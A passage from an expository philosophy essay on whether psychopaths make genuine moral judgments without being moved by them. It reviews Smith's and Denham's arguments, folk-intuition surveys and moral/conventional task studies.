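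In *The Moral Problem*, Smith defends this with an imaginary woman who has been blind from birth. A machine attached to her skin lets her feel how surfaces reflect light. She calls tomatoes "red" and grass "green" as reliably as sighted people do, and the same properties of tomatoes and grass explain why she and they choose those words. Does she really understand them? Smith's argument can be set out like this:

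1. The blind woman applies colour words to the right things, and does so because of the same properties that guide sighted people.
2. It is still an open question whether she has mastered colour words, because mastering them may require being able to have colour experiences.
3. So her reliability alone doesn't show that she has mastered them.
4. The amoralist is in a similar position. He applies moral words to the right things because of the right properties, but mastering these words may require being able to be moved by moral judgments.
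5. So his reliability alone doesn't show that he has mastered moral words.

Smith concludes only that externalists can't prove the amoralist has moral concepts by pointing to how well he uses moral words. He doesn't claim to have proved that the amoralist lacks them. Bromwich draws a similar conclusion from Albert and his sofas, but the blind woman is a better comparison for a psychopath, because she need not believe anything odd about colours.

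Many people would say, however, that she does believe tomatoes are red. She can be right or wrong about a particular tomato, disagree with a sighted friend about it, and know that red is more like orange than like blue. Perhaps she doesn't *fully* understand what red is, but incomplete understanding seems compatible with having the belief. If the robber is like her, he may have an incomplete understanding of wrongness and still believe that the robbery was wrong.

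The blind woman also lacks something that is fairly easy to identify. If she gained her sight, she would learn what red looks like. An externalist will say that if the robber began to be moved by his moral judgments, he would gain a new desire but learn nothing. To make the cases parallel, an internalist has to identify something that the robber doesn't know.

Finlay suggests that psychopaths may identify other people's emotions only in the way that people blind from birth identify the colours of the sky and grass, without understanding what the experience is like. He thinks this would be a real gap in understanding, because one can know exactly what an emotion is like for someone else without sharing it. He allows that an intelligent and curious psychopath might learn a lot about emotions indirectly. If Finlay is right, psychopaths lack knowledge of fear and grief, but it takes a further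 argument to show that they therefore cannot judge anything to be wrong.

Lenman compares goodness with deliciousness, which seems to depend more obviously on how people respond. He supposes that the inhabitants of his planet Amorality never eat. Out of curiosity, they study a property of certain substances, and everything that has it turns out to be delicious to human beings. Lenman says that they haven't been judging food to be delicious, because they lack the concept. That seems right about the aliens, but a chef who has lost her sense of taste can still believe that her soup is delicious when diners keep asking for more. Psychopaths resemble the chef in one important way, since they grow up among people who use moral words and can tell them when they have misapplied one.

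Finally, a sighted person still grasps colour words in the dark, because she would see colours in good light. By analogy, someone could have moral concepts and be completely unmoved, as long as he would be moved in better conditions. Smith can accept this, because his internalism applies only to people who are practically rational. His comparison with colour words therefore gives much less support to internalism without exceptions.

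### Evidence that psychopaths lack moral concepts

These arguments about imaginary cases leave open what actual psychopaths understand. *Rational Requirements for Moral Motivation* (Montello 2011) explains conceptual connections with an example that also suggests what evidence of misunderstanding would look like. If a man hears that Sarah is barren and then asks how many months pregnant she is, he shows that he doesn't know what "barren" means. Do psychopaths make similar mistakes with moral words?

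Kennett and Fine discuss what research on psychopaths means for internalism in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. Some of the evidence that might show psychopaths lack moral concepts comes from how they talk and react. They contradict themselves, make exceptions for themselves, and respond weakly to emotional words. Other evidence comes from experiments on whether they can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The philosopher Victor Kumar objects that the first kind of evidence is either inconclusive or counts against psychopaths' grasp of moral concepts only if one already accepts internalism.

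The psychologist Robert Hare describes a man in prison for theft who, when asked whether he had ever committed a violent offence, said no, but that he had once had to kill someone. The man contradicted himself about violence, but we wouldn't conclude that he doesn't know what violence is. If psychopaths contradict themselves on all sorts of subjects, the explanation may be that they pay little attention to whether their statements are consistent. To show that they have a specific problem with moral concepts, one would have to find that they are much less coherent about morality than about, say, money or football.

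Psychopaths also resent being cheated but see nothing wrong with cheating others. This might show that they don't realise moral requirements apply to everyone, which would mean they seriously misunderstand what a moral requirement is. But ordinary hypocrites make exceptions for themselves too. A man who complains about litter and drops his own may understand that the rule applies to him. One could reply that if he really understood this, he would be motivated to follow the rule, but that assumes what internalists are trying to prove.

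Some of the evidence about emotional words comes from experiments in which people decide as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word. Most people respond faster to emotional words than to neutral ones. Williamson, Harpur and Hare (1991) found that psychopaths did not. Their result fits the clinical picture of shallow emotion and suggests that words like "death" don't affect psychopaths in the usual way. But the psychopaths still knew that "death" was a word, and presumably what it meant. Only someone who thinks that moral concepts are partly emotional can infer from this that psychopaths lack them.

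In a more specific test, Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators gave prisoners a priming task, which measures whether seeing one word automatically affects a person's next response. Words for moral wrongs, such as "murder", prompted negative responses in prisoners low in psychopathy. The effect was much smaller or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they responded normally to things that were bad in non-moral ways. The effects occurred in less than a second, so the prisoners could hardly have faked them. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths lack the implicit moral attitudes that normally accompany moral judgment and don't make moral judgments in the sense that other people do.

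Because the difference is specific to moral wrongs, a general shallowness of emotion doesn't easily explain it. But it is a difference in automatic reactions, which can differ from people's considered judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong modelled the test on research into implicit bias, which concerns people who believe in racial equality but have automatic reactions that don't match. Most of us would say that these people judge racial discrimination to be wrong despite their reactions. It is hard to see, then, why the robber's missing reaction should show that he makes no moral judgment.

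### Knowing the words without hearing the music

Denham (2011) gives a fuller account of what psychopaths might fail to understand in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*. She begins with Dan, a successful media personality whom the psychologist Elton McNeil knew as a friend. When Dan was at school, his best friend died of leukaemia. At the funeral, while everyone else was crying, Dan realised he felt nothing. That night he decided he wouldn't miss his parents either, and went to sleep. Yet he could talk about morality like anyone else. An old description of psychopaths is that they know the words of morality but don't hear its music, and Denham takes the comparison with music seriously.

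Denham draws on Iris Murdoch, the British novelist and philosopher, who thought that people find out what morality requires by paying just and loving attention to particular individuals. She compares this with looking at a picture. Most people immediately see a tree in a painting of one. Someone with a certain kind of brain damage might see only lines and colours, but could in principle use a huge rule book to work out from their positions that the painting shows a tree. A person who can't hear harmony could likewise learn the rule that certain notes sound consonant together. Both would often be right, but would be inferring what other people see or hear directly.

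Denham thinks there are also *rule-book* moral judgments. A small child may work out that something is naughty because it makes the baby cry, without yet responding to the baby's distress as a reason to stop. A *basic* moral judgment, by contrast, comes from responding to other people's needs and feelings. Someone who makes one is moved by it, because he experiences another person's suffering as something to relieve.

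Denham argues that psychopaths often have to rely on rules. They do well on standard tests of understanding other minds, but she points out that these mostly concern "cool" states such as beliefs and intentions. Other studies suggest that psychopaths have trouble recognising sadness and fear in faces and voices, and that emotionally detached psychopaths are poor at judging when someone else would feel guilt, shame or remorse. Denham calls the psychopath a "distress egocentrist". He may know that another person is suffering, but he doesn't represent her suffering from her point of view, so his thought doesn't include the urge to make it stop. If Denham is right, the robber's knowledge that the pensioner will be afraid to leave her house is much like his knowledge of her address.

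This is more convincing than saying psychopaths merely report public opinion. A good rule book covers new cases, so it explains how the robber could handle many of them correctly. It also explains why he might still go wrong when the answer depends on how someone feels, and it identifies something he doesn't know, which Smith's comparison with colour words left unclear.

But it doesn't establish unconditional internalism. Denham defines basic moral judgments partly by their origin in responses that already motivate, so they will always come with a motive. She also accepts that ordinary adults sometimes judge by applying rules, and that rules can guide people who are too tired or overwhelmed to feel anything. If those judgments are moral, the robber's may be too. Denham does suggest that nobody can be fully competent morally without being able to make basic judgments. But the man with the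 picture-reading book believes that the painting shows a tree, even if he had to work it out laboriously, and the robber could believe in the same way that the robbery was wrong.

Denham applies her account mainly to judgments about other people's welfare, and allows that it may suit words like "cruel" and "kind" better than "right" and "wrong". A psychopath may well be unable to see that a remark was cruel, if seeing this depends on sensing how much it hurt. But he may need to know only that an act was a robbery to conclude that it was wrong.

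## What ordinary speakers say about people unmoved by their own moral judgments

Most internalists think the link to motivation is part of our concept of moral judgment. If they are right, people who have mastered the concept should hesitate to say that an unmoved person judges an act wrong. Philosophers have conflicting intuitions about such cases. In a poll of 102 specialists in metaethics, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 towards externalism. Many philosophers also hold theories that require one answer or the other, and Björnsson and colleagues suggest that asking people with no such theory might reveal whose intuitions are biased.

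What ordinary speakers say is evidence only about internalism as a claim about concepts. Another version of internalism says that the link between moral judgment and motivation has to be discovered by investigation, as chemists discovered that gold is an element, and this evidence does not test it.

### A psychopath called John

The philosopher Shaun Nichols published the first survey of this kind in 2002. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has killed people for their money and has no emotional reaction to hurting others. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but "just doesn't care". When Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, 85% said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against Smith's view that it is a conceptual truth that rational people are motivated by their moral judgments.

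The students' answers are hard to interpret. The story doesn't rule out that John had some motive to spare his victims, so it doesn't test unconditional internalism. The philosopher Richard Joyce points out that it also doesn't establish that John is practically rational, so it doesn't test Smith's view either. Wanting to hold a murderer responsible may have led some students to say that John understood.

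The result also failed to replicate. Björnsson and colleagues put the same story and question to 93 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and only 48% said yes. Of 40 American college students, 50% did. Nichols's figure of 85% therefore looks unreliable. But an even split is also awkward for internalists who think their claim should be evident to anyone who has the concept.

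### Six stories about Anna

Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, tested several versions of internalism on 176 participants, nearly all of them students. About half had taken some philosophy, but none had studied this debate. In the simplest story, a woman called Anna watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. Participants were asked whether Anna could still think she is morally required to give some. Four other stories added details about Anna's state of mind, and the sixth described a whole society in which nobody is ever motivated to give to the starving.

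| Story | Could she (or they) think giving is required? "Yes" |
|---|---|
| No further details | 76% |
| Anna is mentally healthy | 79% |
| Anna is apathetic | 60% |
| Anna is deeply depressed | 79% |
| Anna is a psychopath | 42% |
| Nobody in the society is motivated | 72% |

The first answer counts against unconditional internalism. To test conditional internalism, Strandberg and Björklund compared answers across stories. If moral judgments necessarily motivate people whose minds are working normally, participants should have said no about the healthy Anna and yes about the depressed one, but they said yes equally often about both.

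A reviewer objected to the story about the society. Communal internalists can accept that nobody in it is moved to help the starving, as long as they are generally moved by their other moral judgments. Strandberg and Björklund therefore wrote a new version in which nobody is ever moved to do anything they classify as morally required, and gave it to 101 students. This time 81% said that these people could still think they were required to do such things. Strandberg and Björklund conclude that people's intuitions give "surprisingly little support" to the best-known versions of internalism.

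The psychopath case is the exception. Participants who had taken some philosophy split almost evenly, but 31 of the others said yes and 58 said no. Lack of motivation can't fully explain the no answers, because most participants allowed that a healthy or depressed Anna could make the judgment without being motivated. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that people without philosophical training think psychopaths make no moral judgments at all, perhaps because the story describes Anna as incapable of empathy. If so, these participants would reject premise (1) of the argument from psychopathy without being internalists.

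The kind of internalism on which a person's history matters fits participants' answers to the five stories about Anna, but not their answers to the new story about the society. A depressed woman was presumably moved by her moral judgments before she became ill, and a healthy one is moved on other occasions, but a psychopath may never have been moved by any. In the society, nobody is ever moved, yet four in five participants said yes.

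### Understanding and believing

Strandberg and Björklund also worked with Björnsson on the later study, whose results were much more favorable to internalism. The team thought Nichols had asked the wrong question. Internalism is about what a person herself thinks is wrong, and people might say that someone "understands" that an act is wrong when they would not say that she believes it.

In their main story, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, and if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She thinks that not choosing it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", yet she has not "even the slightest impulse or desire" to choose it. She is strikingly egoistic and lacks compassion and empathy. As in Eggers's choice between two worlds, the worse option brings no personal gain, so a reader can't easily suppose that Anna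 has a weak moral motive that selfishness outweighs.

Each participant answered one question about whether Anna "understands", "believes" or "herself thinks" that it is morally wrong not to choose the left phone. The team also varied the story.

| Anna's situation | "Understands" | "Believes" | "Herself thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved, because she lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% | 49% |
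| Unmoved, and calls acts "wrong" only because most people do | 51% | 45% | 20% |
| Unmoved, with no explanation | 55% | 36% | not asked |
| Unmoved, because a personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% | not asked |
| Moved, but gives in to her wish for the other phone | 85% | 80% | not asked |

The first row suggests that Nichols's choice of verb mattered. The team also tested whether people attribute understanding to wrongdoers so that they can blame them. In two more stories, Anna tests a rifle by shooting either a hiker or a parked motorcycle. Participants were no more likely to say that she understood when she shot the hiker than when she shot the motorcycle. The team's best remaining guess is that believing something, unlike understanding it, involves endorsing it.

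The second row is their test of Hare's idea that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas. The woman in this case only repeats other people's classifications, and internalists and externalists agree that she isn't making moral judgments of her own. Yet 45% of participants said that she believes the choice is wrong, almost the same as the 46% who said this of the unmoved Anna in the first row. Björnsson and colleagues infer that when people say an amoralist "believes" an act is wrong, they may not be crediting her with a moral judgment. They therefore give little weight to the 46%, and conclude that a majority probably have an internalist concept and that many of the others may have one too.

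This argument works less well for the last column. In the study, 49% of participants said that the egoistic Anna "herself thinks" the choice is wrong, but only 20% said so when she was just following other people's usage. So participants could tell a borrowed opinion from one of her own. The 49% result is the study's strongest evidence for externalism, although in a smaller Swedish sample only 32% gave the same answer.

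Björnsson and colleagues take the other rows to suggest that people assume by default that moral judgments motivate, and make exceptions when something explains why a particular one doesn't. Listlessness is a familiar explanation, egoism is less convincing, and the third story offers none. A conditional internalist would expect roughly this pattern, but so might an externalist who thinks that people use motivation as evidence of judgment. Some of the differences were also small enough to be due to chance. The team accepts that the results don't refute externalism, and that conditional internalism might not be enough to support noncognitivism.

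### Why the studies disagree

In the first study, 79% of participants said that a healthy, unmoved Anna could think she was required to give. In the second, only 36% said that an Anna whose indifference had no explanation believed her choice was wrong. The first question was about what is possible and the second about what is true of Anna, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Similarly, a man who wears a wedding ring could be unmarried, but he probably isn't. Someone who thinks that moral judgment without motivation is possible but rare is an externalist, and could answer yes in the first study and no in the second.

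Björnsson and colleagues avoided "could" because participants might have read it as "for all we know" and said no merely because they found it unlikely that Anna made the judgment. That would be a serious problem if most participants had said no, but most said yes in every case except the psychopath's.

The story in the second study emphasized that Anna classifies actions just as the rest of us do, so that doubts about her other mental states would not affect the answers. But it put "morally wrong" in quotation marks throughout and never had Anna simply condemn anything, so readers might reasonably wonder whether she really thought the actions were wrong.

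The first study has its own weakness. Because giving money away costs something, some participants may have imagined that Anna was slightly inclined to give, despite being told otherwise. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, by Buckwalter and Turri, adds that people can discharge a duty to help the poor through past help, whereas past honesty doesn't entitle anyone to lie. Participants may therefore have thought that Anna had already been motivated often enough.

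Buckwalter and Turri's main explanation is that "belief" has two ordinary senses. A *thin* belief only represents something as true. A *thick* belief also involves some further commitment, such as approving of what one believes or acting on it. In one of their stories, a sandwich shop worker who used to be honest has become resentful, has lost all motivation to be honest, and lies about his overtime. Only 17% of participants said that he believes he ought to tell the truth, but 76% said that "at least on some level" he thinks so. Participants didn't accept the second wording in every case. When the story was about a politician who had never supported any help for the poor, only 6% said that on some level he thinks he ought to help them.

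Buckwalter and Turri suggest that Strandberg and Björklund's participants mostly said yes because "thinks" brings the thin sense to mind. This can't be quite right, because Strandberg and Björklund presented their stories in Swedish, and in the phone study "herself thinks" produced about as many yes answers as "believes". Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, also tested the English verb, using a story about Jane, who agrees that it is wrong to pay $15 for headphones that should cost $150 but doesn't care and buys them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement was 6.0 with the claim that Jane *knows* she shouldn't buy them and 2.7 with the claim that she *thinks* she shouldn't. In Michael's case, the phrase "at least on some level" probably made more difference than the verb did.

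Shields also checked whether people say that an amoralist "understands" that an act is wrong because they take her to be reporting public opinion. In his stories, someone agrees with a friend that it is wrong to have an abortion to avoid parenthood, or to use marijuana recreationally, but does it anyway without caring that it is wrong. The friends have just acknowledged that there is no consensus, so she has none to report. Shields analysed the answers of the 77 participants who themselves thought the act was wrong. They were still much more willing to say that the amoralist understood that it was wrong than that she believed it was. A reviewer suggested that she might be talking about what other people's principles commit them to, much as Lenman says of the dissenting amoralist. Shields replies that participants are unlikely to have reasoned so elaborately.

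Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it, so it is odd to say that Jane knows she shouldn't buy the headphones but doesn't think so. But people say similar things about non-moral subjects. An earlier experiment that Buckwalter and Turri describe concerns Karen, whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but answers "true" when a physics exam asks whether the earth revolves around the sun. Nearly half the participants said that she knows the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it.

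This weakens the case for internalism. If "believes" often implies commitment, whatever the belief is about, the participants who denied that Anna believes her choice is wrong may have meant only that she isn't committed to that view. They need not have had any special view about moral judgment.

Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the dispute between internalists and externalists is merely verbal, because internalism is true of thick belief and externalism is true of thin belief. This conclusion is premature because, even if the robber has the thin belief that robbing pensioners is wrong, philosophers can still ask whether people normally express this kind of belief when they sincerely call something wrong, and whether noncognitivists can explain how he has it.

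### What a survey could establish

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, what they say on a given occasion. Many English speakers at first reject "The horse raced past the barn fell", although it is grammatical and means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell". A survey records performance, whereas internalism about concepts is a claim about competence. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has argued on similar grounds that quick answers to a questionnaire can't show what a concept involves.

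Shields replies that people regularly decide whether wrongdoers knew they were doing wrong, so they must be competent with the concept of moral judgment. But competent people still make mistakes, and participants in his own study may have done so. He asked them whether the story stated that the amoralist understood, or believed, that the act was wrong. The story reported only what she said, yet just nine people answered correctly. Shields blames the wording of his question. Björnsson and colleagues have better evidence that their participants were paying attention. Large majorities credited Anna with both understanding and belief when she struggled with temptation, and participants were generally confident in their answers.

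Victor Kumar thinks surveys could count against internalism but could hardly establish it. This seems right. Internalists say that no one can make a moral judgment without being moved by it. If competent speakers readily and reflectively attributed moral judgments to unmoved people, this would be evidence that the concept of moral judgment doesn't require motivation. If speakers refused, even unanimously, externalists could still reply, as they usually do, that the link between moral judgment and motivation is reliable but not necessary. They could also say that calling something wrong normally conveys opposition to it, so an indifferent person who does so sounds insincere.

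Even so, high percentages count against internalism only if participants accept that the person has no motive at all and are not just crediting her with an opinion borrowed from others. The question about what Anna "herself thinks" comes closest to meeting both conditions, and participants split almost evenly on it. It is therefore hard to maintain that unconditional internalism is obvious to everyone who has the concept. Internalists can reply with Eggers's point that people may overlook what their concepts imply, but the more they rely on it, the less they can appeal to ordinary reactions themselves.

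People may not share a single concept of moral judgment. Björnsson and colleagues mention that internalists and externalists may use "moral judgment" for slightly different things, and the same could be true of their participants. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, questions whether moral judgments are all of one kind. He considers the ordinary case of student readers and argues that there is little reason to assume that people's moral judgments about their own conduct all have the same connection to motivation. If he is right, we may learn little about judgments about robbery from a survey about giving to famine victims.

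The participants in all these studies also judged invented characters, and many of them probably got their idea of a psychopath from films. Untrained participants who doubted that a psychopath could think she was required to help may have been relying on a belief about what psychopaths can understand. To find out whether that belief is true, we have to look at studies that tested psychopaths themselves.

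## Can psychopaths tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention?

The best-known experiments on psychopaths' moral understanding use a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for young children in the 1970s. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, believed that until about the age of six, children think an act is wrong only because adults are likely to punish it. Turiel thought even small children could see that hitting a classmate is a different kind of wrong from coming to school in pyjamas. His *moral/conventional task* tests whether people treat moral wrongs as more serious, more general and less dependent on authority than breaches of convention.

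Someone who thinks robbing a pensioner is wrong only because there is a rule against it, as with parking on a double yellow line, seems to have missed something about robbery. If all psychopaths think like this, internalists have a reason to reject premise (1) of the argument from psychopathy, which says that psychopaths make moral judgments. This reason would not depend on the claim that moral judgments motivate, so externalists could not accuse internalists of begging the question.

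### How the task works

The tester describes something that might happen at school and asks about it. The psychologist R. J. R. Blair used eight such stories with adult psychopaths, and Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, used the same ones with teenagers. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano, or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher. Dolan and Fullam asked four questions after each story:

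1. Is it OK to do this?
2. How bad was it, on a scale from 1 to 10?
3. Why is it bad?
4. If the teacher said that anybody can do it, would it be OK?

A typical child says that hitting is not OK, that it is very bad, that it hurts the other child, and that it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. The same child says that chewing gum in class, a standard example from other studies, is not OK but not so bad, that there is a rule against it, and that it would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Some versions of the task also ask whether the act would be wrong at another school or in another country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children answer this way by their fourth birthday, and many earlier. Researchers have found the same pattern in adults, in several countries, and in children with autism.

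The question about the teacher's permission matters most for psychopaths. Dolan and Fullam gave one point each time a participant said that the act would still not be OK, so the maximum was 4 for the moral stories and 4 for the conventional ones. These invented scores show two ways to fail:

| Participant | Moral stories | Conventional stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the usual difference | 4 | 0 | 4 |
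| Thinks that permission makes anything OK | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinks that permission never makes any difference | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Someone can fail to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention either by thinking that permission makes anything OK, even hitting, or by thinking that permission never matters, even for chewing gum.

### The wrong kind of mistake

In 1995, Blair published a study of adult psychopaths. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the participants as patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. Blair concluded that psychopaths were "significantly more likely to fail to make the moral/conventional distinction" (quoted in Sackris, *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*). They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was bad.

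Blair thinks that most people learn the distinction through their reactions to distress. They find it unpleasant to see someone cry or look frightened. As children, they learn to associate hitting with this reaction, so hitting seems bad whatever the teacher says. Nobody cries when two children talk in class, so talking seems bad only because of the rule. On this theory, psychopaths react too weakly to distress to learn the distinction. In a separate experiment, which Sackris describes, Blair and his colleagues showed men pictures and measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. Psychopathic men reacted less than other men to crying faces, but no differently to threatening pictures such as a shark's open mouth.

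On this theory, we would expect psychopaths to say that hitting, like talking in class, is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair's participants made the opposite mistake, tending to say that nothing on the list would be OK even with the teacher's permission.

Blair's explanation was that the patients wanted to be released, and so tried to show that they now respected every rule. This is plausible but incomplete. A patient who could tell moral rules from conventional ones would probably realise that he would impress nobody by forbidding talking in class even when the teacher allows it. Exaggerating in this way suggests that the patients didn't know which rules a reformed person would take most seriously.

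But the explanation also weakens the study. If the participants said whatever they thought would get them released, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed about either talking in class or hitting. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, calls the results "somewhat mysterious" and points out that one could instead take them at face value, in which case these psychopaths may have regarded all rules as moral rules.

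That would be an unusual morality, but other people have given similar answers. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, mention a 1987 study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave mostly "moral" answers about every act in the study, including calling a teacher by his first name. They seem to have counted more acts as morally wrong than the children in Turiel's studies did, and it would be absurd to conclude that they made no moral judgments.

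### Children and teenagers

Blair's later studies of children found a smaller problem. In 1997 he compared children with psychopathic tendencies to children without them. Dolan and Fullam report that the two groups did not differ in which acts they thought were OK or how bad they thought the acts were, and that they mentioned the victim's welfare about equally often. The children with psychopathic tendencies distinguished less between moral wrongs and breaches of convention only when Blair asked them to suppose that the rules had changed. A larger study in 2001 found that such children also mentioned victims less often in this condition.

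So these children knew that hitting was wrong and worse than talking in class. They seem to have been less clear about why the teacher's permission should make a difference to talking but not to hitting.

To study the years between childhood and adulthood, Dolan and Fullam tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offenders' institutions in North West England. They divided the boys into three groups by their scores on the youth version of the psychopathy checklist. Under the ordinary rules, the groups were equally good at telling stories about moral wrongs from stories about breaches of convention. When the teacher gave permission, boys with high scores distinguished less between the two than boys with medium scores. But if psychopathic traits caused this difference, we would expect the high scorers to differ most from the low scorers, and Dolan and Fullam do not report that.

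The high scorers also tended to find both kinds of act more acceptable than the low scorers did, whereas Blair's adult patients had condemned too much. Dolan and Fullam kept the answers confidential from staff, so the boys had less reason to pretend they had reformed. The contrast fits Blair's suggestion that his patients were trying to look good, although age could also explain it.

An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits showed a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits do. It suggests that their moral reasoning may mature with age, or that they may just get better at giving acceptable answers. The difference matters greatly for premise (1), because only in the first case would the adults have come to understand morality better.

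### Removing the reason to condemn everything

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the task so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. They told participants that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to say which. Anyone who put every act in that category would get half of the answers wrong. The researchers tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people who were not in prison.

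With this change, prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that psychopaths' moral knowledge was intact. The result casts serious doubt on the idea that psychopaths in general cannot tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

The total score could still hide a narrower problem, since most of its items have little to do with emotion. If weak reactions to distress cause the difficulty, a man's score on the four affective items should predict his accuracy better than his total does. Aharoni and colleagues found that prisoners who scored higher on the affective items were less accurate, as were those who scored higher on the antisocial items. The affective result fits Blair's theory. The antisocial result is harder to interpret, since it isn't obvious why a record of juvenile delinquency would impair someone's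 understanding of right and wrong.

### Was the new version too easy?

Levy thinks the 2012 version let psychopaths succeed without making any moral judgments of their own. Blair asked his participants whether they themselves thought an act would be wrong without a rule against it. According to Levy, Aharoni and colleagues asked theirs whether *normal people* would think so. An anthropologist can say which acts the people she studies regard as wrong without judging any of those acts wrong herself, and a psychopath might answer the new question the same way. This would be the reporting version of the inverted-commas reply.

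Telling participants that exactly half of the acts were moral wrongs also helped them. If Blair's eight stories had come with this hint, a man who recognised the four about skirts, talking and classroom discipline as breaches of convention could have worked out that the other four were the moral ones. Victor Kumar likewise objects that the 2012 version was easier than Blair's. Levy adds that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in participants' answers, and that intelligent people are better at picking up patterns in how others use words. When these strategies fail, he suggests, people have to rely on their own judgment, and those with the greatest emotional deficits then do worse.

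But intelligence may help people on nearly any test, including one about their sincere beliefs, so the 54% figure doesn't show that the prisoners were merely predicting other people's answers. The objection about the question itself is more serious, because a prisoner could have answered every item correctly while sincerely believing that nothing is morally wrong.

### Blind to morality, or to part of it?

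The philosopher Jesse Prinz used Blair's work to argue that psychopaths have a kind of moral blindness. He writes that "psychopaths seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't", and that they lack moral concepts or at least have very different ones from ours. Premise (1) is false if psychopaths have no moral concepts at all, but if they have unusual ones, they may be like Smith's blind woman, who has never seen red but arguably still believes that tomatoes are red.

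Levy explains what psychopaths might be missing. A teacher can permit hitting, but a blow will still hurt, so anyone who thinks that hitting is wrong because it hurts will see that her permission doesn't make it right. Levy thinks most concepts work this way, including non-moral ones. They apply because of certain facts, and nobody's say-so can make them apply when those facts are absent. A psychopath who doesn't see another child's pain as the reason hitting is wrong couldn't work out the answer this way, but he could still learn from other people which acts they call wrong regardless of permission.

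Levy concludes that many psychopaths do not believe the moral claims they make. The usual internalist argument infers from psychopaths' lack of motivation that they make no moral judgments. Levy instead predicts that psychopaths will deny that certain moral requirements apply to them if researchers ask the right questions and the psychopaths have no reason to make a good impression. But a psychopath who denied this would not necessarily lack a moral concept. He might understand the requirement and reject it, as an atheist understands the claim that God exists and rejects it.

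Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols pointed out in 2007 that even people who can't appreciate reasons based on others' welfare might acquire moral knowledge in another way. Levy grants that part of morality may depend on virtues or on a system of rules. Suppose the robber was brought up to believe that God forbids stealing. The pensioner's fear means nothing to him, but he thinks God's command applies to everyone and that no government could set it aside. He seems to judge that the robbery is wrong, even if he has missed one of the main reasons it is.

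Levy accepts that his argument leaves room for a case like this. He claims only that psychopaths don't understand wrongness insofar as it depends on causing distress. This partial deficit might matter a great deal for whether we should blame them, which is Levy's main concern. But it helps unconditional internalism much less, because a psychopath unmoved by even one moral judgment, such as a judgment about theft or blasphemy, would be a counterexample.

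### Do ordinary adults pass?

All these studies assume that people who make moral judgments will give the usual answers. Kelly and colleagues doubted this, because researchers had mostly tested it with things children do to each other. Blair, for example, had asked psychopathic murderers about schoolyard misconduct. Kelly and colleagues therefore wrote stories about harm between adults, and a few about children, for an online study with 1,635 participants.

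In one story, an officer on a cargo ship finds a sailor drunk when he should be on watch, and whips him five times. Participants read one version set 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and nearly everyone approved of it, and another set in 2004. Some read the older version first, and others read the 2004 version first. Many said the whipping was OK 300 years ago but not in 2004. If a moral wrong is supposed to be wrong at all times, these people were not treating whipping as a moral wrong.

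Other stories varied whether the authorities allowed or prohibited the act. The table gives the percentage of participants who said the act was OK.

| Act | Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

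Kelly and colleagues conclude that people often treat harmful acts as dependent on authority, so the task may not identify a psychologically important kind of judgment. If they are right, a psychopath who says that hitting would be fine with the teacher's permission has not shown that he lacks moral concepts, since many ordinary adults say similar things about spanking.

Kumar defends the task by arguing that the usual features of moral judgments only need to go together in most cases, so a few exceptions don't matter. Other critics have challenged how Kelly and colleagues designed and analysed their study. The order in which participants read the stories also affected their answers in most cases, which suggests that some of their opinions were not very settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the question as still "very much" open.

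Permission can also change facts that matter morally. Levy gives the example of boxers, who waive their right not to be punched. Commandos who volunteer for a course that officially includes rough treatment may similarly have consented to it, but they have not consented to abuse that the Pentagon has banned. A participant who gave different answers about the two cases might be applying one moral principle about consent. This reply works less well for the pupil, who never agreed to a spanking, or for the sailor, who might have had little choice about the ship's discipline.

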